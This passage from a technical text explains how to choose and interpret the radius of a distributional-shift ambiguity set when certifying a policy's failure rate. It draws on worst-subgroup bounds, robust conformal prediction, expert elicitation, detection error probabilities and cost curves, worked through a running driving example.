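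The 156 ordered pairs provide less evidence than 156 independent pairs would, because they come from only thirteen panels. Each panel appears in 24 pairs, so one unusual panel affects many results. The theory also takes the set of systematically shifted covariates as given, but in the tests Jin and Rothenhäusler chose that set from the data. They leave guarantees for this step to future work.

The census data are the closest of the three to an ordinary deployment, since nobody designed the states to be alike. Samples there are large, so sampling error is small and the bound depends mainly on the estimate of $\tau^2$. Coverage fell short for California, New York and Tennessee, among others. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that the shift relevant to the outcome may be larger than the covariate shift, which would violate the assumption that one $\tau^2$ applies to both. They propose increasing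 $\tau^2$ for the outcome as a sensitivity analysis, but the size of the increase can't be determined from the covariates alone.

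## Estimating plausible shift from a single dataset

Sometimes there is only one log and no second site, but the log itself still contains variation. In the running example, the failure rate is 2.5% by day and 15% at night. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2024) use such differences to set the radius. They assume that deployment will differ from the log no more than subgroups of the log differ from the whole. They reason that variation in present data indicates how much to expect later, and that future data could well shift as much as those subgroups do.

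The assumption is easiest to defend when deployment only changes the mix of subgroups. If the failure rate is at most 15% in every subgroup, it is at most 15% in any mixture of them. But this bound holds only if the new site has no new subgroups and the failure rate within each existing subgroup stays the same.

### The worst subgroup of a given size

A subgroup needs a minimum size, because a single failed episode is a subgroup with a failure rate of 100%. Let $\delta$ be the smallest share of the log that counts. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, describe each case by attributes $Z$, such as time of day and weather. With $\mu(Z)$ for the expected cost given those attributes, the highest average cost over any subgroup of at least that size is

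$$W(\delta) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\mu(Z) - \eta,\, 0)\big]\right\}.$$

The formula averages expected cost over the share $\delta$ of cases where it is highest. This is a density-ratio bound with $\Gamma = 1/\delta$, applied to the attributes alone.

Suppose the log of the running example also records the weather:

| Conditions | Share of episodes | Failure rate |
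|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | 2% |
| Day, wet | 20% | 4% |
| Night, dry | 15% | 12% |
| Night, wet | 5% | 24% |

With $\delta = 20\%$, the worst subgroup consists of all the night episodes, and its failure rate is 15%. With $\delta = 50\%$, it also takes in the wet days and a sixth of the dry ones, and the rate is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 24\% + 0.15 \times 12\% + 0.20 \times 4\% + 0.10 \times 2\%}{0.50} = 8.0\%.$$

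The result depends on which attributes define the subgroups. If weather is left out, the worst half of the log has a failure rate of 7.5%. If the outcome itself is included, the rate is 10%, the same as under the earlier density-ratio bound with $\Gamma = 2$. Adding attributes never lowers the worst-subgroup cost, so somebody has to judge which attributes matter.

The analyst also has to choose $\delta$. Li and colleagues suggest setting it to the size of a group that the analyst wants to protect. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, they consider patients aged 50 or older of each race. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so $\delta = 5\%$ covers it and every other group of similar size, including combinations of traits that the analyst didn't list. Such combinations matter in the warfarin data because the model's error varied much more across combinations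 of age and race than across either one separately.

Alternatively, the analyst can fix the highest acceptable cost and solve for $\delta$. With the 10% budget and the four conditions above, every subgroup with at least 37% of the episodes has an acceptable failure rate. Li and colleagues call this share a certificate of robustness, and a smaller share is better. They regard the distances in most earlier work as mathematically convenient but hard to interpret. A share of the population is easier to discuss than a number of nats, although it still involves judgement.

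Estimating the worst-subgroup cost is harder than the example suggests, because a log contains outcomes, not expected costs. If we pick the worst observed group, we can mistake chance for a real difference. Suppose 20 groups of 100 episodes each have a true failure rate of 5%. The chance that at least one group has nine or more failures is 73%, and that group would appear to fail at nearly twice the average rate. Li and colleagues therefore fit a model of $\mu(Z)$ on one part of the data, compute the average over the worst share on another part, and correct for the model's error. With this method, the number of attributes affects the estimate's accuracy only by changing how well the model predicts costs on new data.

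### From a subgroup to a radius

*Robust Validation* concerns prediction sets, sets of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. A score measures how badly an outcome fits a model's prediction, and the set contains every outcome whose score is below a threshold. The standard method, split conformal prediction, puts the threshold at about the 95% quantile of the scores in held-out validation data. This gives 95% coverage on average if new cases come from the same distribution.

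To allow for shift, Cauchois and colleagues put an ambiguity set around the distribution of scores. Let $h_r(\beta)$ be the lowest coverage within radius $r$ for a threshold that covers a share $\beta$ of the nominal distribution. If a miss costs 1 and a hit costs 0, then $h_r(\beta)$ is one minus the worst-case cost. A KL radius of 0.01, for instance, lowers 95% coverage to 91.6%, just as it raised the failure rate in the running example from 5% to 8.4%. The formula is simpler for two other distances:

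$$h_r(\beta) = \max(0,\, \beta - r) \ \text{ (total variation)}, \qquad h_r(\beta) = \beta - \sqrt{r\,\beta(1-\beta)} \ \text{ (chi-squared)},$$

where the second formula holds until it reaches zero. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which applies the method to safe planning, uses the first one. A robust prediction set raises the threshold until $h_r(\beta)$ is 95%.

The first algorithm for choosing $r$ samples directions of possible shift:

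1. Draw many directions at random. Each direction is a weighted combination of the features, such as speed and light level.
2. Along each direction, find the slab with the lowest coverage. A slab contains all cases whose weighted combination lies between two limits, and it must hold at least a share $\delta$ of the data.
3. Raise the threshold until the worst slab reaches 95% coverage in most of the directions, for example 95% of them.
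4. Convert the threshold into a radius by finding the largest $r$ for which it still guarantees 95% coverage.

Suppose the threshold that achieves this covers 98% of the whole validation set. The radius is then 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 in total variation, 0.046 in chi-squared divergence, and 0.016 in KL divergence. Cauchois and colleagues prove that thresholds and radii determine each other when all scores are distinct, so converting the threshold to a radius loses no information.

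They sample directions because searching all of them is intractable when there are many features. Their theorem says that coverage in the worst slabs approaches the target with an error of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{V \log n}{\delta n}},$$

where $V$ measures the complexity of the slabs and grows in proportion to the number of features. With $V = 10$, 2,000 cases and $\delta = 20\%$, this is 0.44 before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The theorem justifies the method for large datasets, but gives no useful guarantee for a log the size of the one in the running example.

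The second algorithm estimates a single worst direction. It splits the data in two and regresses the scores on the features in the first half to find the direction along which scores rise most. Using the second half, it then raises the threshold until the worst slab along that direction has the required coverage. This is faster, but it finds the worst direction only under the strong assumptions that one direction is the worst at every threshold and that scores keep increasing along it. If a model performs poorly at both very low and very high speeds, a linear regression may find no slope at all and miss the problem. Cauchois and colleagues describe this way of estimating the shift as heuristic and leave the right level of robustness as an open question.

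For a policy that is already fixed, there is no threshold to raise. The analyst raises the bound on cost instead:

1. Along each direction, find the slab with the highest average cost, using importance weights if another policy collected the data.
2. Take the smallest bound that covers the worst slab in 95% of the directions.
3. Solve $C(r) = \text{bound}$ for the radius.

In the four-condition example, the worst half of the log has a failure rate of 8.0%, which corresponds to a KL radius of 0.0081 nats. The worst fifth has a rate of 15%, which corresponds to 0.070 nats. Converting the failure rate to a radius doesn't change the bound, but it makes the bound comparable with estimates from other sites and extends it to shifts unrelated to subgroups. With the first radius, the bound covers any change that moves the cost distribution by at most 0.0081 nats.

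These radii are divergences between cost distributions. If divergence is measured between distributions of the full data, restricting the log to any fifth of its cases is a shift of $\log 5 = 1.61$ nats. With that radius, the worst-case failure rate would be about 73% instead of 15%.

### When the true shift exceeds the radius

Let $r^{*}$ be the actual divergence between the deployment scores and the validation scores. Cauchois and colleagues prove that, apart from a small correction for finite data,

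$$\text{coverage} \ge h_{r^{*}}\big(h_r^{-1}(1-\alpha)\big),$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the target. The inner term is the share of nominal cases that the threshold covers, 98% in the example above. The outer function then gives the worst that a shift of size $r^{*}$ can do to that share.

If shift is measured in total variation, coverage is at least the coverage without shift minus the size of the shift. With 98% coverage before the shift, a radius of 0.03 guarantees 95%. If the true shift is 0.08, coverage is still at least 90%, so underestimating the shift by 0.05 lowers the guarantee by five percentage points. In chi-squared divergence, the maximum loss grows with the square root of the shift. If the true shift is four times the radius of 0.046, coverage falls by at most six points, from 98% to 92%.

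The corresponding limit for a policy is $C(r^{*})$. Suppose the analyst certifies a failure rate of 8.0% with a KL radius of 0.0081, and the true divergence $r^{*}$ is 0.02. The certificate may be wrong, but the failure rate is at most 9.9%, so a certificate is still useful when its radius is slightly too small. The analyst can't use the theorem to work out how small the error is, though, because $r^{*}$ is unknown.

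### Tests on new data

Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on image collections that other researchers had recreated by closely following the original protocol. They trained a classifier on 70% of the original images and used the rest for validation. The figures below are averages over 20 random splits.

| Re-collected test set | Target coverage | Coverage of the standard method |
|---|---|---|
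| CIFAR-10 (2,000 images, 10 classes) | 95% | 88% |
| ImageNet (10,000 images, 200 classes) | 90% | 80% |

The robust sets gave higher coverage than the standard ones, and were not much larger, whether the radius was estimated with sampled directions, regression, or a classifier trained to separate high scores from low ones. This is encouraging, since the new images did not arise by selecting a slab of the old ones. The shift was also larger than one might expect from the careful protocol. A fall in coverage from 95% to 88% requires a chi-squared divergence of at least about 0.10 between the score distributions, and a fall from 90% to 80% requires at least about 0.11.

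Another experiment reweighted nine standard regression datasets to create a shift and fixed the radius at 0.01 in chi-squared divergence, roughly the median size of the shifts. On five datasets, the standard method's average coverage fell below the 95% target while the robust method's stayed above it. The divergences on those datasets were 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 3.65, all above the radius. A large shift in the data can evidently leave the scores almost unchanged or move them in a harmless direction. Meeting the coverage target in such a test therefore doesn't show that the radius was large enough for every shift of the same size.

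In a driving experiment, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested what happens when the relevant subgroup is missing from the calibration data. They used nuScenes, a public collection of driving data that includes Boston and Singapore. A simple model predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading. They drew a safety ball around the predicted position, meant to contain the true position 90% of the time. They calibrated the ball on 1,000 vehicles driving straight and tested it on vehicles that were turning.

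| Allowed change in the prediction errors | Safety ball, centre to edge | Average coverage of turning vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 m | 66.9% |
| Up to 8 m for every vehicle | 31.1 to 31.5 m | 91.8% to 92.3% |
| Up to 5 m for every vehicle, and any change for 5% of vehicles | 30.2 to 36.7 m | 90.5% to 96.9% |

The ranges in the last two rows cover methods with different guarantees. The 30.2 m ball reached 90% on average over repeated calibration samples, but it reached 90% in only 66% of those samples. The 36.7 m ball reached 90% in every sample.

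Long and colleagues supplied the allowances of 8 m and 5 m as inputs rather than estimating them from the straight-driving data, and they describe estimating the size of the shift from data as an open problem. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable allowance restores coverage, but not that anyone could have found that allowance beforehand. Even 8 m was slightly too small for the theorem to apply. The 90th percentile of the error rose from 20.2 m for straight driving to 29.7 m for turning, so some errors must have grown by at least 9.5 m. The ball still covered enough vehicles because the allowance for finite calibration data added nearly 3 m.

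In the same data, the 90th percentile differed by only 0.2 m between Boston and Singapore. A shift radius estimated by comparing these two cities would have been far too small for a change from straight driving to turning. A search over subgroups of a log containing both kinds of driving might well have found that difference. If the log had contained only straight-driving vehicles, neither method would have revealed it.

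### Changes that affect every case

Subgroups can't reveal a change that affects all of them at once. If worse roads in a new city double the failure rate in all four conditions, the overall rate rises to 10%, but the worst half of the old log still has a failure rate of 8.0%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) objects more generally that the setting of *Robust Validation* includes no data from which to estimate the size of the shift.

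The ambiguity set does contain some changes that affect every episode, since a KL radius of 0.0081 covers a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 8.0% whatever the cause. But the radius came from differences between subgroups, and there is no particular reason to expect a general deterioration to stay within that range.

Using time as a direction is a partial remedy, and Cauchois and colleagues mention that it may deserve special attention. If a supplier changed the braking system halfway through the log and failures rose in all conditions, the later episodes form a slab with a higher failure rate. Past changes that affected every case then count towards the radius. This helps if the log covers a long period and the next change resembles earlier ones, but the log contains no evidence about kinds of change that have not yet happened.

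If contexts from the new site are available, the radius can be smaller. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reweights the validation data to match the new contexts and uses the radius only for changes in outcomes given the context. In the new city with more night driving, where reweighting alone gave 7.5%, a KL radius of 0.009 for outcomes in each context is just large enough to cover the rise in the night failure rate, and it gives a bound of 10.9%. This is much closer to the true rate of 9.5% than the 18% bound from a single radius, but choosing 0.009 required knowing the new failure rate at night, which cannot be estimated from the contexts alone.

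*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* proposes adjusting the prediction sets as outcomes arrive to keep coverage near its target. This can correct for changes that affect every case, but it requires outcomes from the new environment, and a certificate has to be ready before the policy runs there.

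## Asking experts for the radius

A company opening in its first foreign city may have no second site for comparison and no subgroup in its log that resembles the new city. It may still have traffic engineers and local drivers who know how the two cities differ, but none of them can say how large the KL divergence will be. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2019) remark in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* that a decision-maker would struggle to relate a KL radius of 0.01 to product sales, taxi demand or portfolio returns. The divergence also depends on which variables the analyst includes, so even an expert used to thinking in nats would need the full list first. The analyst therefore has to ask about something the experts know and compute the radius from their answers.

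### A shift in an average

Suppose a feature such as speed has a normal distribution in the log, and its mean in the new city is $s$ standard deviations higher. If $z$ is the speed in standard deviations from the old mean, the logarithm of the density ratio is $sz - s^2/2$. In the new city $z$ averages $s$, so the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = s^2 - \frac{s^2}{2} = \frac{s^2}{2}.$$

The radius of 0.2 that Blanchet and colleagues suggested for Michigan corresponds to a shift of 0.63 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of speed is 10 km/h, the analyst can ask a traffic engineer, who may well have an opinion, whether the average speed in the new city could differ by more than 6.3 km/h.

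Some experts find shares easier to judge than standard deviations. An analyst can ask them what share of trips in the new city will be faster than the typical trip in the old one, as in the third column below. The last column concerns a different kind of shift, in which a single rare event becomes more common.

| KL radius | Shift in the mean of a normal feature | Share of new values above the old median | Highest rate of an event that makes up 1% of the log |
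|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 standard deviations | 56% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 62% | 5.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 74% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 84% | 22% |

Asking experts only about the mean misses any change in the spread. If speeds in the new city have the same average but a standard deviation 20% larger, the divergence is 0.038, the same as if the mean had shifted by 0.27 standard deviations.

The radius is harder to get from an expert when there are several features, because the divergence depends on how they move together. Suppose speed and following distance have a correlation of 0.9, and an expert expects each average to change by 0.3 standard deviations. If both rise, the divergence is 0.047. If one rises while the other falls, which is much less likely given the correlation, the divergence is 0.9. An expert who judges the features one at a time can't distinguish these cases, so the analyst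 has to ask how the features will shift together. Like any radius measured on features, the resulting radius may be far larger than the shift in the policy's cost.

### Named scenarios

Experts often find it easier to describe a situation than to give a number. They might say that the new city has more night driving, a rainy season, or older vehicles with worn brakes. The analyst turns each description into a distribution, computes its distance from the log, and takes the largest distance, or a high quantile of the distances, as the radius.

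The log with four conditions from the previous section, day or night and dry or wet, can serve as an example.

| Scenario | Failure rate | KL divergence of conditions and outcomes | KL divergence of failures alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much night driving | 7.5% | 0.105 | 0.006 |
| Twice as much wet weather | 6.0% | 0.144 | 0.001 |
| Both together | 9.0% | 0.248 | 0.014 |
| Worn brakes, which double the failure rate in every condition | 10.0% | 0.023 | 0.021 |

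The worn brakes do the most harm but have the smallest divergence in the third column, because they change none of the driving conditions. An analyst who uses the largest value in that column, 0.248, gets a worst-case failure rate of 26%, although no expert described anything worse than 10%. Using the largest value in the last column gives a bound of 10%, the failure rate of the worst scenario. With that radius, the bound also covers changes that nobody named, provided they move the failure rate no further.

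If the analyst can compute a failure rate for each scenario, it seems sensible to report those rates alongside the certificate, because a reader can dispute a concrete claim, such as one about worn brakes, more easily than a radius of 0.021.

The largest distance depends on how imaginative the experts were, since adding scenarios can raise it but never lower it. A quantile can fall as the list grows. If the experts add 16 mild variations on rain to the four scenarios above, the worn brakes become one scenario in 20, and a 90% quantile leaves them out. The rank argument for sites doesn't apply here, because the scenarios are not exchangeable with the deployment. A quantile is meaningful only if the experts assign a probability to each scenario and to "none of these".

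That last probability may be large. Blanchet and colleagues use a general ambiguity set because the causes of concept drift are an "unknown unknown" that nobody can list or model. A radius based on named scenarios is therefore least reliable for the shifts that motivated the method.

### Detection error probability

Macroeconomists have a similar problem. In Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's work, a household or planner doesn't fully trust its model of the economy, so it looks for decisions that also do well under nearby models. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, propose guarding against the models that the data could not easily distinguish from the original. Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, had already used this idea in a model of saving and asset prices,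 and Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, present it as a way to keep the amount of robustness plausible.

The question for the expert is now how often a statistical test may confuse the two distributions. Okubo (2018), in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, sets out the usual procedure, which needs only small changes for a radius:

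1. Choose a radius and find its worst-case distribution.
2. Simulate many datasets from the nominal distribution, each as large as the real one, and count how often a likelihood-ratio test picks the worst-case distribution instead.
3. Simulate datasets from the worst-case distribution and count how often the test picks the nominal one.
4. Average the two error rates. The result is the detection error probability.
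5. Repeat with other radii until this probability equals a chosen value, such as 10%.

At a radius of zero, the distributions are identical and the test does no better than chance, so the probability of error is 50%. It falls as the radius grows.

For a normal variable, a formula replaces the simulation. If the cost rises in proportion to the variable, the worst case in a KL ball is a shift of the mean by $s = \sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations. The test compares the average of the $n$ observations with the midpoint between the two means, which is $s/2$ away from each. Since the average has a standard error of $1/\sqrt n$, the detection error probability is

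$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{s\sqrt n}{2}\right) = \Phi\left(-\sqrt{\frac{nr}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With a radius of 0.2 and 10 observations, the term under the root is 1 and the error probability is 16%. With 100 observations it is below 0.1%.

Okubo applies such a formula to published estimates for American consumption, based on 235 quarters of data, to find how much distrust of the model would account for observed asset prices. In the simpler of two models, the worst case lowers average quarterly growth by about 0.25 standard deviations, a divergence of 0.03 nats per quarter. The detection error probability is 3.0%. People can at least discuss whether a household should fear a model that the data would rule out 97% of the time, though the answer is a matter of judgement.

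Anderson and colleagues mostly use Chernoff's upper bound on the error probability, because exact probabilities are hard to compute for nonlinear processes. In the normal case the bound is $\tfrac12 e^{-nr/4}$, where $r$ is the radius and $n$ is the number of observations. With a radius of 0.2 and 10 observations, the bound is 30%, almost twice the true 16%. An analyst who set the bound to 16% would get a radius of 0.46 instead of 0.2.

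#### Why past data are the wrong yardstick

Solving the formula for the radius shows what kind of radius it is. If $z$ is the normal quantile for the chosen error probability (1.645 for 5%), then

$$r = \frac{2z^2}{n}.$$

The sampling radius for a 95% upper bound, from the section on sample size, is $z^2/(2n)$. The detection radius is four times as large and shrinks at the same rate. With 2,000 episodes and an error probability of 5%, the detection radius is 0.0027, which gives a worst-case failure rate of 6.7% in the running example. This bound is below the new city's rate of 9.5%, and more data from the old city would lower it further.

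So the detection error, like any sampling radius, reflects what past data cannot rule out about the old environment, not how different a new one may be. This doesn't count against its original use, because Anderson and colleagues study a decision-maker who fears that the model was wrong all along, and a long record is relevant evidence about that. They add that in applications, economists usually assume the nominal model did generate the data, so the misspecification the decision-maker fears may be "just in his head". They also call their detection problem too simple in some ways, because it compares only two models, treats them as equally likely beforehand and fixes the amount of data.

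Balter and Pelsser (2015), in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing*, object to relying on past data for both the nominal model and the radius. They imagine a test at some future date instead. The set then contains every model that this test would detect with a probability below 80%, if it wrongly rejects the nominal model 5% of the time. Nobody has to run the test, because its power can be calculated in advance. For models driven by continuous normal noise, the drift may shift by at most

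$$k = \frac{0.84 + 1.64}{\sqrt T} = \frac{2.48}{\sqrt T}$$

standard deviations per year, where $T$ is the number of years until the test. The corresponding KL divergence over the whole period is $k^2T/2 = 3.08$, whatever the horizon.

They give equivalent values of 468 for the chi-squared divergence and 1.57 for total variation, on the scale that runs to 2. Like 3.08, these values apply to the entire future record. Reading 3.08 as a radius for a single episode would be a serious mistake, because in the running example a divergence of 3.00 is already enough for every episode to fail.

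Over a horizon of 200 episodes, 3.08 nats comes to 0.0154 nats per episode, and the worst-case failure rate is roughly 9.3%. Over 2,000 episodes, it comes to 0.0015 nats per episode, and the rate is 6.3%. A longer horizon lowers the bound because a longer test can detect smaller shifts. But planning to run the policy for longer doesn't make the new city more like the old one. Balter and Pelsser interpret the horizon as the period over which the analyst expects no structural break, and moving to a new city is arguably such a break on the first day.

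The future test is more convincing if someone will actually run it. A team that will check the failure rate after 200 episodes and can withdraw the policy has some reason to worry mostly about shifts it would not detect by then. It still needs a separate argument about the damage during those first 200 episodes, when larger shifts are possible.

### Benchmarks from a known variable

Experts who can't say how much an unrecorded factor matters may still be fairly sure that it matters less than some factor they know well. Researchers who estimate causal effects from observational data already make such comparisons when they worry about a hidden confounder, an unrecorded influence on both treatment and outcome.

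In *Making sense of sensitivity*, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) use the example of a study on whether being injured in an attack on their village changes the attitudes of civilians in Darfur towards peace. Within a village the attacks were arguably indiscriminate, except that militias targeted women for sexual violence. An expert could therefore argue that no unrecorded factor is likely to be as strongly associated with being harmed as gender is. Cinelli and Hazlett bound the bias that would result from a confounder as strong as gender, or some multiple as strong. They measure a factor's strength by the share of otherwise unexplained variation it accounts for in the treatment and in the outcome.

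In a linear regression, the bias from a hidden factor is its impact times its imbalance. Impact is the difference in outcomes between people with different values of the factor, and imbalance is how unevenly the factor is spread between treated and untreated people. The change in a policy's cost has the same form. The failure rate is 12.5 percentage points higher at night than by day, and the new city has 20 points more night driving, so the overall failure rate rises by 2.5 points.

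If the log had not recorded the time of day, this rise from 5% to 7.5% would have looked like an unexplained change in outcomes. The analyst can ask experts whether some factor missing from the log might affect failures as much as time of day does and differ as much between the cities. If they say yes, the allowance is 2.5 points, or a KL radius of 0.0057 on failures. If they say "twice the effect", the allowance is 5 points and the radius is 0.021, nearly four times as large. The analyst therefore has to apply the multiple to the effect and then recompute the radius.

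The choice of benchmark can determine whether the allowance is large enough. Suppose the analyst knows about the extra night driving and expects a failure rate of 7.5%. Adding an allowance as large as the effect of night driving gives 10%, which covers the city's true rate of 9.5%. If the benchmark is instead the doubling of wet weather, the allowance is only one point and the total of 8.5% is too low. This comparison also relies on the observed factors being informative about the hidden ones, as they were at the replication sites that Jin and colleagues studied, where everyone followed a common protocol.

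Many studies compare the hidden factor directly with the estimated effects of the recorded ones. Cinelli and Hazlett show that this can mislead, because leaving out a confounder distorts those estimates too, even when the confounder is independent of the benchmark variable. Their formal bound avoids this problem, but *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) explains that the hidden factor must be uncorrelated with the recorded ones, or else the comparison must concern only the part of it that they do not predict.

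Driver fatigue shows why this is awkward for an expert. Fatigue is more common at night, so the 12.5-point difference between night and day already includes some of its effect. The expert should therefore be asked how much fatigue differs between the cities among drivers on the road at the same hour, which is much harder to answer than whether fatigue matters as much as darkness.

### Tail probabilities and tolerance for loss

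Ma and colleagues translate the radius into a chance of loss. They solve two versions of an investment problem. In one, the investor maximises the worst-case return over an ambiguity set. In the other, the investor trusts the nominal distribution but limits the probability of a large loss. They treat the radius and the probability limit as equivalent if both versions have the same optimal value. In their example, a radius of 0.01 is equivalent to allowing at most a 2% chance that the portfolio's return falls below −13%.

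A portfolio manager can understand that statement, but its translation into a radius is unstable. Ma and colleagues computed equivalent radii for four kinds of assets from about 40 years of daily returns. For US Treasuries, with a 2% limit on the chance of a large loss, the radius was 0.000002 when they modelled returns with a heavy-tailed distribution and about 70 million times smaller when they used a normal distribution. For equities, raising the permitted chance of a loss from 2% to 5% left the radius almost unchanged. These are not KL radii, because they used a divergence suited to heavy tails, but KL radii would also depend on the nominal distribution.

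More fundamentally, the manager's answer describes a preference. The 2% refers to losses under the nominal distribution, before any shift. Someone who dislikes losses will choose a strict limit even if the future is certain to resemble the past. Ma and colleagues themselves say that a small radius only sets how heavily the standard deviation of returns counts, so it controls the investor's attitude to risk.

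Blanchet and colleagues similarly suggest asking managers what insurance premium the firm would accept, meaning how much expected reward it would give up if nothing changes in exchange for protection in case something does. The firm can then use the largest radius that lowers worst-case reward by no more than this amount. This is a reasonable way to choose between policies, but a certificate needs evidence of how likely and how large the damage is, and the amount a firm would give up for protection doesn't provide it.

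The analyst can also turn a question about tails into one about the environment by asking how common an event could become. Suppose hard braking makes up 1% of the log and the expert says it could reach 5.5% in the new city. The table of mean shifts and event rates then gives a KL divergence of 0.05. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence of the full data is at least this large, and it may be larger because other things may shift too. If the event is failure itself, the expert's answer already bounds the policy's cost, and the radius adds nothing for that policy. The same reasoning applies to judgements about the size of the worst subgroup, which experts can give as a share of the population.

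### Turning several opinions into a distribution

The analyst should ask the expert for a distribution over the radius, because a single value does not show how unsure the expert is. The usual way is to ask for a few quantiles of the quantity the expert can judge. Asking for the lowest and highest plausible values before the median helps, because people who name a central value first tend to stay too close to it. Experts should also answer before seeing the worst-case cost at each radius, so that they cannot adjust their answers to get the policy certified.

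Suppose an engineer thinks the mean shift is equally likely to be above or below 0.08 standard deviations, and 90% likely to be under 0.20. Because a larger shift always means a larger radius, these quantiles convert directly to a median radius of 0.0032 and a 90% quantile of 0.02. In the running example, the worst-case failure rates at these radii are 6.8% and 9.9%. Converting the average shift does not generally give the average radius. If a shift is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.0 standard deviations, the average shift of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.18, but the average radius is 0.26.

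Research has long found that people are overconfident in judgements of this kind. Their intervals are often too narrow and miss the true value more often than stated. The formula for the radius squares the limit, which magnifies the error. Suppose the engineer's limit of 0.20 really has a 75% chance of holding instead of 90%. If the size of the shift follows the positive half of a normal curve, the correct 90% limit is 0.29 standard deviations. The radius doubles to 0.041 and the worst-case failure rate is about 12%, so a policy that seemed just within its 10% budget is over it.

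The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) combines the answers of several experts through discussion. The experts first read a common summary of the evidence and write down their quantiles privately. A facilitator fits a distribution to each expert's answers and shows the group all the distributions. The experts then explain their differences and agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after hearing them. Discussion can bring out facts that only one expert knew, such as a planned change to the speed limit. But a confident or senior expert can also pull the group towards their own view, so SHELF uses the private round and the facilitator to guard against this.

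Roger Cooke's classical model combines the answers by a formula, and weights experts by their performance on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, and the experts do not. For each one, an expert gives a 5%, 50% and 95% quantile, which divide the possible values into four ranges. In the long run, a well-calibrated expert's true values fall into those ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $q$ stands for these shares, $\hat q$ for the observed shares and $N$ for the number of questions, the calibration score is

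$$\Pr\big(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat q, q)\big),$$

where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. (This is the same large-sample result that calibrated the sampling radius, applied to an expert instead of a log.)

Two experts each answer ten questions. For the first, two true values fall below the expert's 5% quantile, two fall above the 95% quantile and three fall in each middle range, which gives a calibration score of 0.10. For the second, only one true value falls outside the outer quantiles and the rest split almost evenly between the middle ranges, which gives a score of 0.68. The method multiplies this score by a measure of how concentrated the expert's distributions are, so an expert who gives very wide intervals gets little weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get none. If the two experts' distributions are equally concentrated,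 the second gets nearly seven times the weight of the first.

The test questions need to resemble the question about the radius, so they should ask about earlier shifts that the experts have not seen, such as how much the average speed or the share of night driving differed between pairs of cities. Good scores on general questions about traffic would be weaker evidence, since an expert can know a city's average speed without knowing how much another city's may differ from it.

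A company with ten such shifts on file can also estimate a radius from them directly, as in the section on other sites. Experts add most when the new site differs in kind from all the earlier ones, but that is also when the test questions are least useful for deciding which experts to believe. To check elicited radii directly, the company can record each one before deployment, measure the actual distance afterwards, and count how often the distance stayed within the radius over many deployments. Keeping that record takes little work, but a company that rarely enters new cities will need years to tell a 90% limit from a 75% one.

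## Reporting cost as a function of the radius

All the methods so far produce a single radius. An analyst can instead compute the worst-case cost $C(r)$ at every radius $r$ and plot the resulting cost curve. Readers can then look up the worst-case cost at whichever radius they find believable. They can also find the critical radius, which is the smallest radius at which the worst-case cost reaches the budget.

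### The shape of the curve

Under KL divergence, $C(r)$ is the smallest value of $(r + \log \mathbb{E}_P[\exp(\lambda\,\text{cost})])/\lambda$ over all positive $\lambda$. For any fixed $\lambda$, this expression is a straight line in $r$ with slope $1/\lambda$. Since all these slopes are positive, the cost curve never falls as the radius grows. The curve is also concave, because it is a minimum of straight lines, so it gets flatter as the radius grows.

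We can show that $C$ is concave without using the formula. Suppose two environments have divergences of 0.01 and 0.03 and costs of $C(0.01)$ and $C(0.03)$, respectively. An equal mixture of them has a cost equal to the average of those two costs and a divergence of at most 0.02, so $C(0.02)$ is at least that average. The same argument works for chi-squared divergence, total variation and the Wasserstein distance with $p = 1$.

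For a small radius, the curve is close to $\mathbb{E}_P[\text{cost}] + \sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\text{cost})}$, the approximation from the section on sample size. Because of the square root, the curve is vertical at $r = 0$. In the running example, the first 0.01 of radius adds 3.4 percentage points to the worst-case failure rate, and the next 0.01 adds 1.5.

| KL radius | Worst-case failure rate | Square-root approximation | 95% upper bound from 2,000 episodes |
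|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.001 | 6.0% | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.0207 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 0.05 | 13.2% | 11.9% | 14.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 14.7% | 18.8% |
| 0.2 | 23.6% | 18.8% | 25.3% |

The approximation is too low at larger radii because failures are rare, which skews the cost distribution. Linear interpolation between two computed points also underestimates the worst case. For example, a line from 5% at radius 0 to 10% at radius 0.0207 gives 7.4% at radius 0.01, where the true worst case is 8.4%.

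The last column uses a logged failure rate of 5.8%, the 95% upper bound, instead of 5%. When the cost has only two values, a higher logged rate raises the curve at every radius, so the resulting bound holds at all radii at once with 95% confidence. For other costs, an upper bound computed separately at each radius holds with 95% confidence only at a radius the reader picks before seeing the data.

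### Two curves can cross

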